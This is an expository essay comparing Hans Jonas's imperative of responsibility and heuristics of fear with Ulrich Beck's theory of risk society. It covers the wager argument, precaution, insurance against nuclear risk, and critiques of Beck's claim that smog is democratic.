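# Hans Jonas and Ulrich Beck on the Dangers of Modern Technology

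## Hans Jonas: the duty to keep humanity in existence

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) and Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) were German thinkers who each wrote a widely read book about the dangers of modern technology. Jonas, a philosopher, studied under Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger and left Germany in 1933. *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age* (Chacón Aguirre, 2023) recounts that he fought in the British army during the Second World War and afterwards learned that his mother had died at Auschwitz. He later taught at the New School for Social Research in New York, and he worked on ancient religion and the philosophy of biology before turning to ethics. He was 76 when *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* came out in 1979. The English version, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, followed in 1984. Beck, a sociologist, taught for much of his career in Munich. His *Risikogesellschaft* appeared in 1986 and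 was published in English as *Risk Society* in 1992.

Both books reached a West German public that was already arguing about nuclear power and pollution. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the south-west, and the utility never built it. In the early 1980s the press was full of reports that acid rain was killing the forests, and in 1983 the Greens entered the federal parliament. In April 1986, the year of Beck's book, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, writes that Jonas's book reached readers who were increasingly aware of ecological and atomic threats, and that the environmental movement made it a standard reference but read it selectively. The book sold more than 200,000 copies in Germany, a lot for a long and difficult work of metaphysics.

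### How technology changed human action

Jonas had set out the core of the argument seven years earlier, in a Los Angeles lecture that *Social Research* printed in 1973. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972) starts from a chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that praises man for ploughing the earth and netting the fish of the sea. In the poem, the earth stays unwearied and the sea inexhaustible despite this cleverness. People could not do nature lasting harm, so they needed no ethics for dealing with it. Morality applied inside the city, between people alive at the same time, as in "Love thy neighbor." Nobody blamed a person for the remote and unintended effects of a well-meant act, and everyone took human nature as fixed.

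Jonas argues that modern technology has removed each of these conditions. Its effects now reach across the planet and across generations, and many of them cannot be undone. They also accumulate, and because each act changes the situation in which the next takes place, past experience becomes a poor guide. The young science of ecology had shown that people can damage the biosphere as a whole, and Jonas holds that we are responsible for whatever we have the power to damage. According to Alencastro (2009), in *Hans Jonas e a proposta de uma ética para a civilização tecnológica*, Jonas started from the atomic bombs of 1945 and then came to see a second danger, a gradual apocalypse brought on by ordinary technical progress.

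Human beings have also become material for engineering. Jonas's most developed example is prolonging life. If people lived much longer, a population of stable size would have fewer births and fewer young people, and if nobody died it would have no births at all. He suspects that longer lives would not be worth this loss, because only newcomers see the world for the first time, but he explicitly declines to give a verdict. He argues that nobody before had to decide how long a human life should be, and that no older ethics helps with the decision. He says the same of redesigning the human genome and of controlling behaviour with drugs or electrodes, which he expects would easily shift from relieving patients to relieving society of difficult people.

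The last step in Jonas's diagnosis concerns knowledge. Kant thought that ordinary intelligence was enough to tell a person what duty required. Jonas answers that under modern conditions a person also needs to know the distant consequences of an action, and cannot, because our ability to predict the effects of technology lags behind our ability to build it. He calls this "the excess of our power to act over our power to foresee" and concludes that ignorance is itself a reason for restraint. One can accept the diagnosis and still hesitate over that conclusion, because we are also ignorant of what restraint will lead to. The last objection in this section is based on this point.

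### The imperative of responsibility

Kant's categorical imperative requires each person to ask whether the principle behind an action could become a universal law without contradicting itself. Jonas points out that this test does not rule out human extinction, because there is no contradiction in the idea that humanity will end one day, or that the living might sacrifice the existence of later people for their own happiness. He therefore proposes a different kind of rule: "Act so that the effects of your action are compatible with the permanence of ..."

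Jonas gives three other versions. In the negative one, the effects of an action must be "not destructive of the future possibility of such life." The plainest is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." Under the most general, people must include the "future wholeness of Man" among the things they will when they choose. All four versions concern real effects, whereas Kant's universal law is a thought experiment. Unlike Kant, Jonas also addresses his rule to public policy, since hardly any private act can endanger the species.

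The word "genuine" adds a second requirement to survival. A future in which people lived on as contented, chemically managed creatures would also break the imperative. It is much less clear what genuine humanity is. Theis collects the phrases Jonas uses for it ("the true human being", "the idea of man") and finds only an outline behind them, perhaps a secular version of the biblical image of God. A more modest reading comes from a passage that Chernilo (2017) quotes in *Responsibility*, where Jonas sets aside any particular picture of man and asks us only "to keep open the horizon of possibilities" that comes with the species. On that reading, the duty is to protect the existence of beings who can still choose and answer for their choices. This view is easier to defend but settles fewer of the hard cases about drugs and genes.

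### The heuristics of fear

Since nobody can observe the far future, Jonas needs a way of finding out what the imperative protects and when something threatens it. He calls his method of discovery the heuristics of fear. It rests on his view of how people come to know values, which the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* summarises as the claim that we are better equipped to perceive an evil than to say what the highest good is. Few people could define human dignity, but many would recognise its loss if they pictured a school that kept its pupils diligent with drugs, one of the examples in the 1972 lecture.

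The method has two requirements, according to a review of the 1984 translation, the Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith*. People must work out the possible consequences of a technology in vivid detail, and they must let the fate of future generations move them. The second requirement departs from Jonas's view in 1972, when he thought that fear works only for consequences close enough to affect us. He thought distant ones required awe before the sacred, which he did not expect a secular age to recover. By 1979 he held that people have a duty to cultivate the fear rather than wait for it to come by itself. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, defends Jonas against the charge of eco-authoritarianism and interprets the method as a form of public communication, meant to bring about voluntary change while that is still possible.

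In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas pairs the method with a decision rule, to which he devotes a separate section. When forecasts conflict, the bad one takes priority over the good one. One reason is that large technologies move in big steps and leave little time to correct mistakes, whereas natural evolution moves in small steps and can tolerate many of them. Another is momentum. People are free to take the first step, but what they have already built then pressures them to take later ones.

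Jonas also defends alarmists. People prophesy doom in order to prevent it, he says, so it would be unjust to mock them afterwards because things turned out well. That is fair, but a false alarm and a successful warning look much the same in retrospect, so his readers cannot easily learn from past prophecies which prophets to trust.

### The wager argument

In the book's next section, on gambling, Jonas grants that nearly every action puts other people's interests at some risk, and that banning all such risks would make action impossible. He bans only gambles that make "the existence or essence of man as a whole" into "a stake in the hazards of action", in the words quoted by the Claremont Review of Books.

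An invented case shows how strict this is. Suppose a new technology would make human life better by a tenth, for everyone and for good, and carries a 1% chance of killing everybody. Let V be the value of the human future without it. Refusing the technology yields V. An expected-value calculation multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results, so adopting it yields

0.99 × 1.1V + 0.01 × 0 = 1.089V.

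Adoption comes out ahead by almost 9% in this calculation, and any benefit larger than V/99, a little over 1% of V, would be enough to put it ahead. Counting all the generations to come would make V enormous, which would reverse the result if the benefit were a fixed amount. If the benefit is a permanent improvement, the size of the future makes no difference, because the benefit grows along with V.

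Suppose that a hundred such technologies arrive in turn, each with the same benefit and the same risk. Each is worth adopting if judged by expected value. By the end, the expected value has risen to about 5,000 times V, and the chance that anyone is still alive has fallen to 37%. Someone who trusts expected value will consider this a good series of bets, but Jonas would refuse the first one.

Jonas gives several reasons against risking humanity's existence for the sake of betterment. The people taking the risk would be staking something that does not belong to them, since most of those who would lose do not exist yet and cannot consent. Even if everyone now alive agreed, they would have no right, in his view, to end the species. He also thinks the loss cannot be measured on the same scale as the gain. The existence of people who can have duties is, in the words of the 1972 lecture, "the very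 premise of all obligation", and no improvement within human life can compensate for removing it. He adds that anyone prepared to take such a risk must think rather badly of human life as it already is.

Jonas does not say how likely extinction must be before his ban applies. A one-in-a-hundred chance clearly counts as staking humanity's existence, but almost anything people do has some minute chance of contributing to the end of the species, and a literal ban would rule it all out. Treating extinction as an infinite loss in a calculation of risks does not solve the problem. Every option with any chance of extinction would then come out infinitely bad, and the calculation could no longer rate a one-in-a-billion chance as better than a one-in-two chance. The ban is workable only if it is limited to serious possibilities, and somebody has to judge which those are.

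### The newborn and the value of being

Moral theories often base duties on consent, or on exchange between people who can help and harm one another. Neither basis applies to people who will live in five hundred years, because they have agreed to nothing and can do nothing for us. Jonas also holds that what does not exist has no claims. The duty to the future must therefore, in his words, be "independent of any idea of a right and therefore also of a reciprocity" (quoted in the journal Philosophy World Democracy).

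Jonas finds a duty of this sort in parents' care for a newborn child. The infant has made no contract and offers nothing in return. The duty arises without any promise, because the parents have all the power and the child has all the need. Theis adds that parental responsibility covers the whole of the child's life without a break, is directed at the future, and aims to raise a person who will one day carry responsibility too. Jonas sees a second case in the statesman, who takes on a similar duty by choice and for a whole community.

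The obvious weakness of the comparison is that the newborn already exists. People who have not been conceived cannot call for care as a baby does, and the question is whether there ought to be any such people. For Alencastro, the great difficulty in the theory is the step from parents' devotion to their own children to concern for all future humanity. Jonas himself admits that a duty toward what does not exist, and has no need to exist, is hard to justify in theory and perhaps impossible without religion. The example of the newborn illustrates one-sided responsibility but cannot show that humanity must continue, so Jonas turns to metaphysics to justify that claim.

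Jonas begins with what we each know from our own experience, that human beings act for purposes and that their purposes affect what happens. Humans are also products of evolution, and Jonas thinks it incredible that purpose should have arisen from a world with no trace of it. He therefore infers that some form of striving, mostly without consciousness, runs through living nature and perhaps through nonliving matter too. Achieving a purpose is good for the creature that has it, and failing is bad, but these goods are only relative to that creature. Jonas then takes it as an axiom that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and that a world with it is infinitely better than a world without it. What is good in itself ought to exist, and once its existence depends on beings who know this and can act, they ought to preserve it. Humans are the only such beings we know of, so their first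 duty is to ensure that humans continue to exist.

### Whether an "ought" can follow from an "is"

The standard objection comes from David Hume and, in another form, from G. E. Moore. A description of the world, however complete, is not enough to establish what anyone ought to do. If nature contains purposes, deriving a duty from that fact requires a further premise.

Jonas replies that the objection assumes the picture of nature he rejects. If science begins by excluding value from nature, it will find none there, but that exclusion was a decision about method and does not prove that nature has no value. He also offers the newborn as a counterexample, a being whose mere breathing places an undeniable "ought" on those around it. The first reply has some force, because it shows that the gap between facts and values is a philosophical thesis open to dispute. The second is weaker. Nearly everyone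 who sees a helpless infant sees a reason to help, but that may be because of values they already held, not because they deduced the reason from the infant's breathing.

The axiom is the weakest part of the argument. Theis finds the move from purposes to a good in itself unclear, and he points to a footnote in which Jonas concedes that the axiom has something of an *argumentum ad hominem*, because it exploits a preference for being over nothingness that his readers already have. Dinneen does not think this is a fallacy, since a writer may legitimately argue from what his audience accepts. In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Bertrand Guillaume (2019) makes the more damaging objection that Jonas's reasoning is about value from beginning to end, rather than slipping into it from fact by accident, and so risks being circular.

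Guillaume seems to be right. Jonas has not derived the duty from nature. He has argued only that if the existence of responsible beings is good in itself, then those with the power to end it must not do so. Most people will accept that premise, and in 1972 Jonas himself had called the corresponding thought "persuasive and undemonstrable." The gap in his argument matters only when someone rejects the premise. Jonas says that humanity ought to go on even if unhappiness were always to outweigh happiness, but he cannot point to a mistake in the reasoning of a pessimist who thinks such a world would be better empty.

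### When holding back is also dangerous

The other objection is to the rule rather than its foundations. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, makes it in *Laws of Fear* (2005) against the precautionary principle, which scholars often trace back to Jonas. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm. Sunstein objects that every option carries risks. A country that closes its reactors for fear of an accident may burn more coal, which is also harmful. A strong ban on risky steps therefore forbids keeping the reactors, closing them and everything in between. He argues that people believe the principle guides them only because some dangers come to mind easily and they overlook the rest.

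A small change to the invented case creates a problem for Jonas. The technology still carries a 1% chance of ending humanity, but it would also protect against a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, that otherwise has a 3% chance of doing so. Giving priority to the bad forecast no longer helps, because the worst forecast is human extinction with or without the technology. If doing without the technology also counts as staking humanity's existence, the wager argument rules out both choices.

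Jonas might say that an asteroid does not count, because his imperative covers only the effects of actions and an asteroid is not an effect of anyone's action. But this reply conflicts with his own model of responsibility, a parent's responsibility for a child. Letting a child starve is the clearest case of irresponsibility, even though the parent has, in the narrow sense, done nothing.

Jonas has a better answer in the section on wagers, where he allows a statesman to stake a nation's existence to avert a supreme evil, but never to win a supreme good. Above all, he condemns gambling for improvement. He does not quite apply this distinction to the species himself, but if we do, the original case stays forbidden, because the only thing wrong was that life could have been a tenth better. In the altered case, survival is at risk either way, so the sensible course is to take the smaller risk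 and adopt the technology. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a related defence in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). He would apply the rule of avoiding the worst outcome only where people lack reliable probabilities, care fairly little about the gains they give up, and face an outcome they cannot accept. Sunstein too supports special precautions against catastrophe, as long as people count the dangers of the precautions themselves.

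So the objection does not leave Jonas paralysed, but his answer leaves the ban on gambling for gain with little to forbid, because promoters can describe almost any technology as protection against some disaster. Jonas also cannot easily treat restraint as the safe default, because he thinks technological civilisation is already drifting and would keep drifting if people held back from a new step. People who want the smaller risk must compare the chances of disaster from acting and from holding back, and for that they need the kind of forecasts that Jonas thought technology had made impossible.

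## Ulrich Beck: how society produces, defines and denies its risks

Jonas's rule depends on forecasts. Beck wrote about the people who make and dispute them, such as scientists who measure a danger, officials who set a limit for it, firms that profit from it, and parents who suspect it has made their child ill. He wanted to know how these people come to agree that a danger does or does not exist.

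### From distributing wealth to distributing dangers

In *Risk Society*, Beck (1992) says the main conflicts of industrial society were over the distribution of wealth. As long as people were hungry, they put up with the smoke and poison that came with ending scarcity. Then Western welfare states removed the most pressing need, while industry grew until its side effects threatened life. Conflicts over who bears these dangers joined the older ones over wealth. Beck dates the start of this change in West Germany to the early 1970s at the latest, but he is more cautious than his title suggests and writes, "We do not yet live in a risk society."

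Earlier societies also faced dangers. Columbus took risks, though mainly with his own life and his crew's. Sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century reportedly choked on its fumes before they could drown. People could smell that danger, which came from a lack of sanitation. Beck is interested in dangers that come from too much industry and that people cannot smell. His main example is radioactivity, along with toxins in air, water and food. People feel hunger directly, but they need a laboratory to tell them that their tea contains DDT, and then have to rely on strangers to judge whether the dose matters.

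### What a statement of risk contains

In 1985 West Germany's Council of Experts on Environmental Issues reported that mothers' milk often contained significant concentrations of DDT and two other toxic substances used in pesticides. The council could not determine where these substances came from. For Beck, such a finding becomes a risk of modernization only when it is connected to a cause. He imagines a woman in a suburban Munich flat nursing her three-month-old son. Connecting her milk with the chemical industry means tracing a chain through the farmers who use the industry's products and the European farm rules that push them to produce so intensively. Nobody can see this chain, so it has to be inferred, and an opponent can contest every link.

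The finding also lacks a judgement about what is tolerable. A concentration is too high only by some standard of how people ought to be able to live, so every statement of risk contains, often unnoticed, an answer to the question "how do we wish to live?" This is what Beck means by "There is no expert on risk." Chemists can establish how much DDT the milk contains, and toxicologists can often find out what it does to a liver, but neither can establish how much liver damage is acceptable in exchange for cheap grain. Beck still thinks experts are needed, since even protesters who attack them rely on measurements. Without science, they could not perceive what they are protesting against.

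### Averages, limits and reactor accidents

The same council stated that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average". Beck replies with the example of two men who have two apples. One of them eats both, so on average each has eaten one. Similarly, an average dose can be harmless while some people receive a dangerous one. He admits that everyone's exposure might be close to the average, but to know that, the council would have had to study how exposure was distributed, as well as the other poisons the same people take in. The council did this to a small extent, since its next sentence mentions dangerous concentrations sometimes found in children who live near industrial plants. Beck complains that it distinguished people by region and age but never by income, occupation or diet.

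Beck also objects that authorities set an official limit for each substance separately, although people eat, drink and breathe many substances at once, and some may strengthen the effect of others. He compares this to a gang of poisoners who ask the judge to acquit them because each gave the victim less than the permitted dose. Animal tests alone do not establish what the limits for people should be. Guinea pigs are three to five thousand times more sensitive than hamsters to TCDD, the dioxin that escaped at Seveso in Italy in 1976, and the tests do not show which of the two people resemble.

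Reactor safety studies estimate how probable certain accidents are and how much damage they would do. According to Beck, these studies count only what can be quantified, and so they limit the hazard from the start to what engineers can manage. They leave out, for example, the spread of nuclear weapons and how long a decision binds later generations. Whatever they leave out becomes a "residual risk" that everybody has to live with.

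He also objects to the arithmetic itself. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 100,000 people. The expected toll is

0.000001 × 100,000 = 0.1 deaths a year,

the same as at a road junction where one person dies every ten years. Few people would regard the two as equivalent. Beck holds that any probability is too large "when one accident means annihilation", which is close to Jonas's wager argument and has the same trouble with minute probabilities. But a reactor accident, however terrible, would not annihilate humanity, and an analyst who thinks large accidents are worse than many small ones can give them extra weight. The objection works better against what the studies omit than against estimating probabilities at all.

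### How careful science can deny a risk

Much of the denial Beck describes involves no lying. By 1985 parents across West Germany had formed more than a hundred groups because their children suffered from pseudo-croup, an illness that leaves small children coughing and gasping for air at night. The parents blamed sulphur dioxide, but scientists told them the connection was unproven. Investigators had found the attacks surprisingly common at short-term levels of 200 micrograms per cubic metre, half what German rules allowed. The parents also showed that official readings stayed within the limit only because they were averages of the worst districts and leafy ones.

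That is a respectable answer by the normal standards of research, but Beck points out that if a scientist wrongly denies a link, he risks a blemish on his reputation while the children suffer the harm. The stricter the standard of proof, the fewer risks anyone recognises and the longer the pollution goes on. Beck contrasts Germany with Japan, where judges had begun to accept a statistical correlation between pollution and disease as sufficient grounds for making firms pay. He says much less about the opposite mistake, in which people blame a harmless substance and give up something useful. A lower standard of proof would make that mistake more common.

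Risks are easiest to deny where people are poor. Beck quotes a report from Sri Lanka of people spreading DDT with their bare hands. Because the hunger that pesticides relieve is visible and the poisoning is not, the poisoning can spread without resistance. In richer countries, he adds, critics are told that they are alarmists and that more research is needed, while companies find that remedies for risks sell well. Unlike hunger, which can be satisfied, the demand for safety has no natural limit.

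### Reflexive modernization

Beck fits all this into a theory of "reflexive modernization," his term for the stage at which modern society undermines its own industrial foundations and has to revise them. By "reflexive" he mainly means that modernization has begun to act on itself, rather than that people stop to think about it.

Beck compares the present with the nineteenth century, when modernization dissolved feudal society and produced industrial society. He argues that the same process is now dissolving industrial society, which was only half modern. It proclaimed equality but assigned men and women their roles by birth. Its scientists doubted everything except the foundations and consequences of their own work. Its citizens elected parliaments, but firms and laboratories decided which technologies would reshape their lives, a kind of decision-making Beck calls sub-politics. When women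 take paid jobs, or when protesters turn scientific doubt on the scientists, they apply modern principles to areas of life that had been exempt from them. Beck therefore regards the environmental movement as a product of modernity rather than a revolt against it, and he attributes the upheaval to modernization's success.

West German farmers increased their use of artificial fertiliser from 143 kilograms per hectare in 1951 to 378 in 1983. Yields rose much more slowly, and intensive cultivation was wearing out the soil it depended on. Beck calls this a boomerang effect, because the damage comes back to those who caused it.

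The British sociologist Anthony Giddens arrived at a similar theory largely on his own, as Scott Lash and Brian Wynne note in their introduction to the English edition. Giddens came from general social theory and was interested in how people keep revising their lives in light of new knowledge and how they come to trust expert systems they cannot check. Reflection therefore matters more in his version than in Beck's. In *Reflexive Modernization* (1994), which the two wrote with Lash, Beck explicitly distinguished reflection from the self-confrontation he had in mind.

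### What Beck added after 1986

Several ideas that readers now associate with *Risk Society* came later. One is "organized irresponsibility," an arrangement in which many bodies help to cause a danger and none can be held accountable for it. The term comes from the subtitle of *Gegengifte* (1988), and the English *Risk Society* includes it in a note that refers to the later book. Beck had already described such an arrangement in 1986, without naming it. If pesticides poison the soil, the farmers can point to the market, the manufacturers to their licences, and the authorities to the scientists who advised them. "Everyone is cause and effect, and thus non-cause," Beck writes. By calling the irresponsibility "organized," he blames the rules. For example, when there are many polluters, a law that demands proof against a particular one protects them all.

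It is unclear when Beck first used the insurance argument. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a danger, so their refusal to cover a plant contradicts the engineers who call it safe. Wehner (2012), in *Grenzen der Versicherbarkeit*, finds no insurance criterion in the 1986 book and traces it through Beck's work from the late 1980s onwards. Yet the book's English edition describes nuclear plants as "not privately insured or insurable". Beck must have revised the text for translation, because that edition also mentions Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. He may have added the remark about insurance then. He later went much further, treating the absence of adequate private cover as the institutional sign that a society had become an uncontrollable risk society.

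"Manufactured uncertainty" is uncertainty that human decisions and knowledge create, as opposed to dangers that come from nature. The term dates from the 1990s. Giddens used it in *Beyond Left and Right* (1994), and Mythen's *Ulrich Beck* (2004) attributes the closely related idea of "manufactured risks" to both Giddens and Beck. In *Living in the world risk society*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Beck (2006) connects manufactured uncertainty with what he calls not-knowing. His example is the coolants known as CFCs. For roughly 45 years after their discovery, until the chemists Rowland and Molina suggested in 1974 that they destroy the ozone layer, nobody knew that this risk existed.

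This is a harder problem than the one in the 1986 book, because a laboratory can find DDT in milk if somebody asks it to look, but with the later kind of not-knowing, no one has a reason to look. Beck observes that governments facing a possible terrorist attack with weapons of mass destruction act on ignorance whether they go to war to prevent it or assume that there is no danger. Jonas's rule of giving priority to the bad forecast met the same difficulty.

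### Whether smog is democratic

"Poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic" is Beck's best-known line and his most criticized. It suggests that pollution affects people regardless of class, which is often untrue. *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987), by the United Church of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice, found that minorities made up on average 24% of the population in American postcode areas with one commercial hazardous-waste facility, against 12% in areas with none. Mythen objects more generally that Beck's universalism leaves out the different ways people deal with risk in their daily lives.

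Beck writes that wealth accumulates at the top and risks at the bottom, and he gives much of the evidence himself. He reprints a report on Villa Parisi, a Brazilian slum of 15,000 people surrounded by refineries and chemical works, where most children had asthma or other illnesses. He also discusses the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which had killed 3,000 people by the end of the first week. But he argues that as hazards spread, money tends to buy less protection from them. The rich can choose their food, but they drink from the same water supply and breathe the same air as everyone else. Pesticides exported to poor countries also return to rich ones in imported tea and cocoa.

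This is persuasive for nuclear fallout but much less so for a chemical plant, which people with money can move away from. Beck also maintains that people who suffer from a risk take nothing from those who escape it, which is one reason he thinks risk does not divide society as property does. That is true, but people who escape a risk can still gain by exposing others to it. In his own examples, companies moved dangerous plants to places with low wages and weak enforcement, and their owners profited from a danger that others bore. In the 2006 lecture, Beck concedes that powerful actors can define risks so that others bear most of them, and he compares these "relations of definition" to Marx's relations of production. That is a better theory, but it contradicts his claim that smog is democratic.

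### What insurers cover

The insurance argument is easier to test, because insurers keep records. Wehner reconstructed how West German insurers dealt with nuclear power from the 1950s to the 1980s, with the United States for comparison. The sources were the company archives of Allianz in Munich and ERGO in Düsseldorf, trade journals, newspapers and anti-nuclear pamphlets. In 1957, 81 German insurers formed a pool to share the risk. They covered technical faults and damage to the plants, which they called normal risks. They considered liability to the public after a catastrophe uninsurable, and most of it went to the state.

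The pool's net premiums exceeded its net claims in every year that Wehner lists except 1979, the year of the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

| Year | Net premiums (million DM) | Net claims (million DM) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| 1975 | 21.3 | 0.6 |
| 1978 | 31.3 | 6.6 |
| 1979 | 40.0 | 55.6 |
| 1980 | 41.0 | 22.6 |
| 1987 | 150.7 | 6.5 |

So insurers did cover reactors, and profitably, but their cover was far too small for the severe accidents that worried Beck. In the United States, private liability cover was limited to $60 million and the government guaranteed another $500 million, while the Atomic Energy Commission had put the damage from a severe accident at $7 billion. The two sums together would have paid for 8% of that. In 1960 West Germany adopted the same figure of 500 million, but in marks instead of dollars. The insurers' profits are also weak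 evidence of safety, because we can learn little from two decades with few claims about an accident that might happen once in thousands of years.

The dates are a stronger objection to Beck's theory than the profits. Insurers refused to cover the catastrophic risk in the 1950s, when commercial nuclear power was just beginning, so their refusal cannot mark a shift from industrial society to risk society around 1970. Wehner argues that the limits of insurability change with experience, legislation and the hope of future business. He also shows that opponents of nuclear power were citing the insurers' caution well before Beck based a theory on it.

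Research on other hazards suggests that insurance is a poor test of whether a risk is calculable. Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, report findings that challenge many of Beck's claims about insurability, but they also describe a fragile system in which insurers' own decisions create shortages of cover. *Uncertain Business*, based on ethnographic studies of life, disability, earthquake and terrorism insurance, documents how often insurers work with missing, inadequate or contradictory data. If insurers sell policies without knowing the odds, neither a policy nor a refusal shows whether a risk is calculable.

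Beck could answer that he wrote of "adequate" cover and that 8% is hardly adequate, although Wehner replies that what counts as adequate depends on who is judging and when. The better answer is in the 2006 lecture, where Beck emphasises damage that no payment can make good, such as irreversible climate change, so the argument does not depend on what insurers are willing to sell.

### Real dangers and defined risks

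The most persistent complaint is that Beck cannot decide whether risks are real. In one place he insists on distinguishing the attention people pay to risks from the actual spread of the danger, and warns that risks grow faster when people deny them. Eleven pages later he contradicts this by saying that risks and perceptions of risks are "not different things, but one and the same". Mythen mentions Beck's taste for ambiguity and dramatic effect, and Beck admits in his preface that he wrote "without any methodological safeguards".

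The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that societies select which dangers to worry about in order to defend their own way of life. *Riskante Technologien* treats their approach and Beck's as the two poles of the debate, and criticises the usual compromise, that dangers and sensitivity to them have both increased, as theoretically unsatisfying. In *Gegengifte* Beck distanced himself from any cultural relativism about danger. By 2006 he defined a risk as the anticipation of a catastrophe, so that it is never simply real but always "becoming real". He even called it irrelevant whether the world is objectively safer than before, since people who expect disaster feel compelled to act anyway.

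The formula explains why a forecast can make a market crash or a minister resign before anything has happened. But Beck cannot consistently call the actual danger irrelevant, because he accuses the authorities of denying risks, and they can only deny a danger that exists whether or not anyone acknowledges it. He needs a more modest position, in which the poison and its effects are real, knowledge of them is fallible, and people decide together how much of the poison they will accept. Most of what he writes about milk, lead and reactors fits that position.

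The dying forests, one of Beck's favourite examples, show why the difference matters. Most of Germany's trees were still standing decades later. The alarm may have been exaggerated, or the filters that power stations installed in the 1980s may have helped, or both. Finding out requires comparing what people feared with what was happening to the trees.

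## Where Jonas and Beck part: knowledge, moral grounds and who should decide

Beck knew Jonas's work but made little use of it. The English edition of *Risk Society* lists *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* among the references for its preface, yet neither the preface nor its only note mentions Jonas. In the last chapter, Beck discusses in vitro fertilisation and cites a 1984 manuscript by Jonas on technology, ethics and biogenetics. He acknowledges that Jonas and others have discussed the ethical problems competently, then moves on to another subject.

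Beck is interested in how doctors could alter the meaning of parenthood without asking anyone. By his count, the technique had led to more than 500 births by early 1984, while expert commissions were still writing their reports on its consequences. Clinics could begin without the debate that a parliament would have had to hold before making such a change. Beck compares treating this as a question of scientific ethics to reducing the power of a monarchy to the morals of the royal family. Even if the king is a decent man, his subjects still have no say. German writers often credit Beck with a blunter comparison, of ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental jet.

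Jonas and Beck largely agree about how the dangers arise. Alencastro finds the same profile of risk in both and thinks Jonas dealt with it more radically. That is right about the diagnosis, but people who share a diagnosis can still disagree about how anyone recognises such a danger and who may decide what to do about it.

### Whether fear reveals a danger

Jonas's heuristics of fear rests on the idea that people learn what they value by picturing its loss. Beck makes a similar point when he calls risks "objectified negative images of utopias", since a warning of catastrophe shows what kind of life people want to keep. He also agrees that a forecast can be reason enough to act. In 1985 West Germany's environmental council reported that nitrate from fertiliser had hardly reached the deep groundwater that people drink. The subsoil was breaking most of it down, but nobody knew how, or how long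 this would last, and the council feared that nitrate would reach the groundwater years or decades later.

Nobody could have found this out by imagining the worst alone. Jonas would reply that fear motivates people to investigate, and he did want scientists to work out the long-range effects of technology. But people can't tell from fear alone what to investigate first, and Beck points out that people with something to sell also spread fear. A company can defend one hazardous product by dramatising the dangers of another. In his example, alarm about the climate makes nuclear power look safer. Jonas's rule of giving priority to the bad forecast can't settle such a case, because both forecasts are bad.

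The example now works against Beck too. The nuclear industry did gain from alarm about the climate, but the climate was warming. Knowing who profits from a warning is a good reason to check it, but can't establish whether the warning is true.

In their introduction to Beck's book, Lash and Wynne describe a case that shows what a dispute can add. British farm workers said that herbicides were making them ill, and the government asked its Pesticides Advisory Committee to investigate. The committee, mostly toxicologists, read the laboratory studies and found no risk. When the workers came back with a thicker file of cases, the committee dismissed it as anecdotal. After more public objections, it again found no danger, but added the condition that manufacturers produce the herbicide correctly and workers use it correctly.

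The workers knew that this often did not happen. The instructions got lost, the right sprayers and adequate protective clothing were often missing, and people sprayed in the wrong weather because the job had to be done. The toxicologists may have been right about the chemical, but they were wrong about how farms used it. This is good evidence for Beck's view that laboratory science alone cannot settle what a risk is, but not for the stronger view that a danger exists only once people have defined it, because the workers were breathing the spray before anyone argued about it.

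Lash and Wynne also describe sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain brought down radioactive caesium after Chernobyl. The contamination lasted much longer than scientists had predicted, and many farmers suspected that some of it came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant. Scientists replied that they could tell the two sources apart. Interviews showed that many farmers were reluctant to voice their suspicion because they had relatives and friends who worked at Sellafield, and some worked there part-time themselves. This is awkward for Jonas, who asks people to cultivate a fear that these farmers had good reason to suppress. It is also awkward for anyone who relies on public argument to reveal dangers, because people may keep quiet about a danger when they or their families depend on its source for work.

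Beck explains better how people find out about dangers, but Jonas is stronger on what to do while those dangers are still in dispute. Beck complains that industrial society already has a rule for this, "in dubio pro progress", under which a risk is treated as nonexistent until someone proves it. A fairer debate would still need a rule, and Jonas at least offers a replacement for cases in which waiting for proof could be fatal.

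### Whether duty comes before politics

For Jonas, the duty to keep humanity in existence does not depend on what anyone wants. Chacón Aguirre describes Jonas's ethics as heteronomous, meaning that obligation comes from vulnerable beings who need care rather than from a law that people give themselves. According to Alencastro, Jonas grounded ethics in a doctrine of being to avoid subjectivism and relativism.

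Beck does not try to prove any duty. He argues that every statement of risk contains a judgement about how to live, and so brings ethics back into firms and laboratories where people thought they had left it behind. He calls risk definitions "an unwanted means of democratization", because they force managers to discuss in public what they used to decide alone.

Beck also has moral commitments. In "Politics in Risk Society", an essay in *Ecological Enlightenment* (1995), he describes the ecological issue as "a systematic, legalized violation of fundamental civil rights". A citizen with poison in her body has suffered an injury, even if a permit allowed it. Beck can say this without metaphysics because he starts from the rights and equality that modern states already proclaim, and complains that they do not apply them to industry. A reader who is not convinced by Jonas's argument from purposes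 in nature to a duty may find this much easier to accept.

But civil rights belong to citizens, and people who will live in five hundred years are not yet citizens of any country. Everyone now alive could join a perfectly open debate and agree to pass the harm on to them. Beck noticed a similar problem with soil, plants and animals, which have "neither vote nor voice", and he suggested, not very seriously, that humanity might need to let grass and earthworms stand for election. As things are, both nature and future people come into the debate when some interested party speaks for them.

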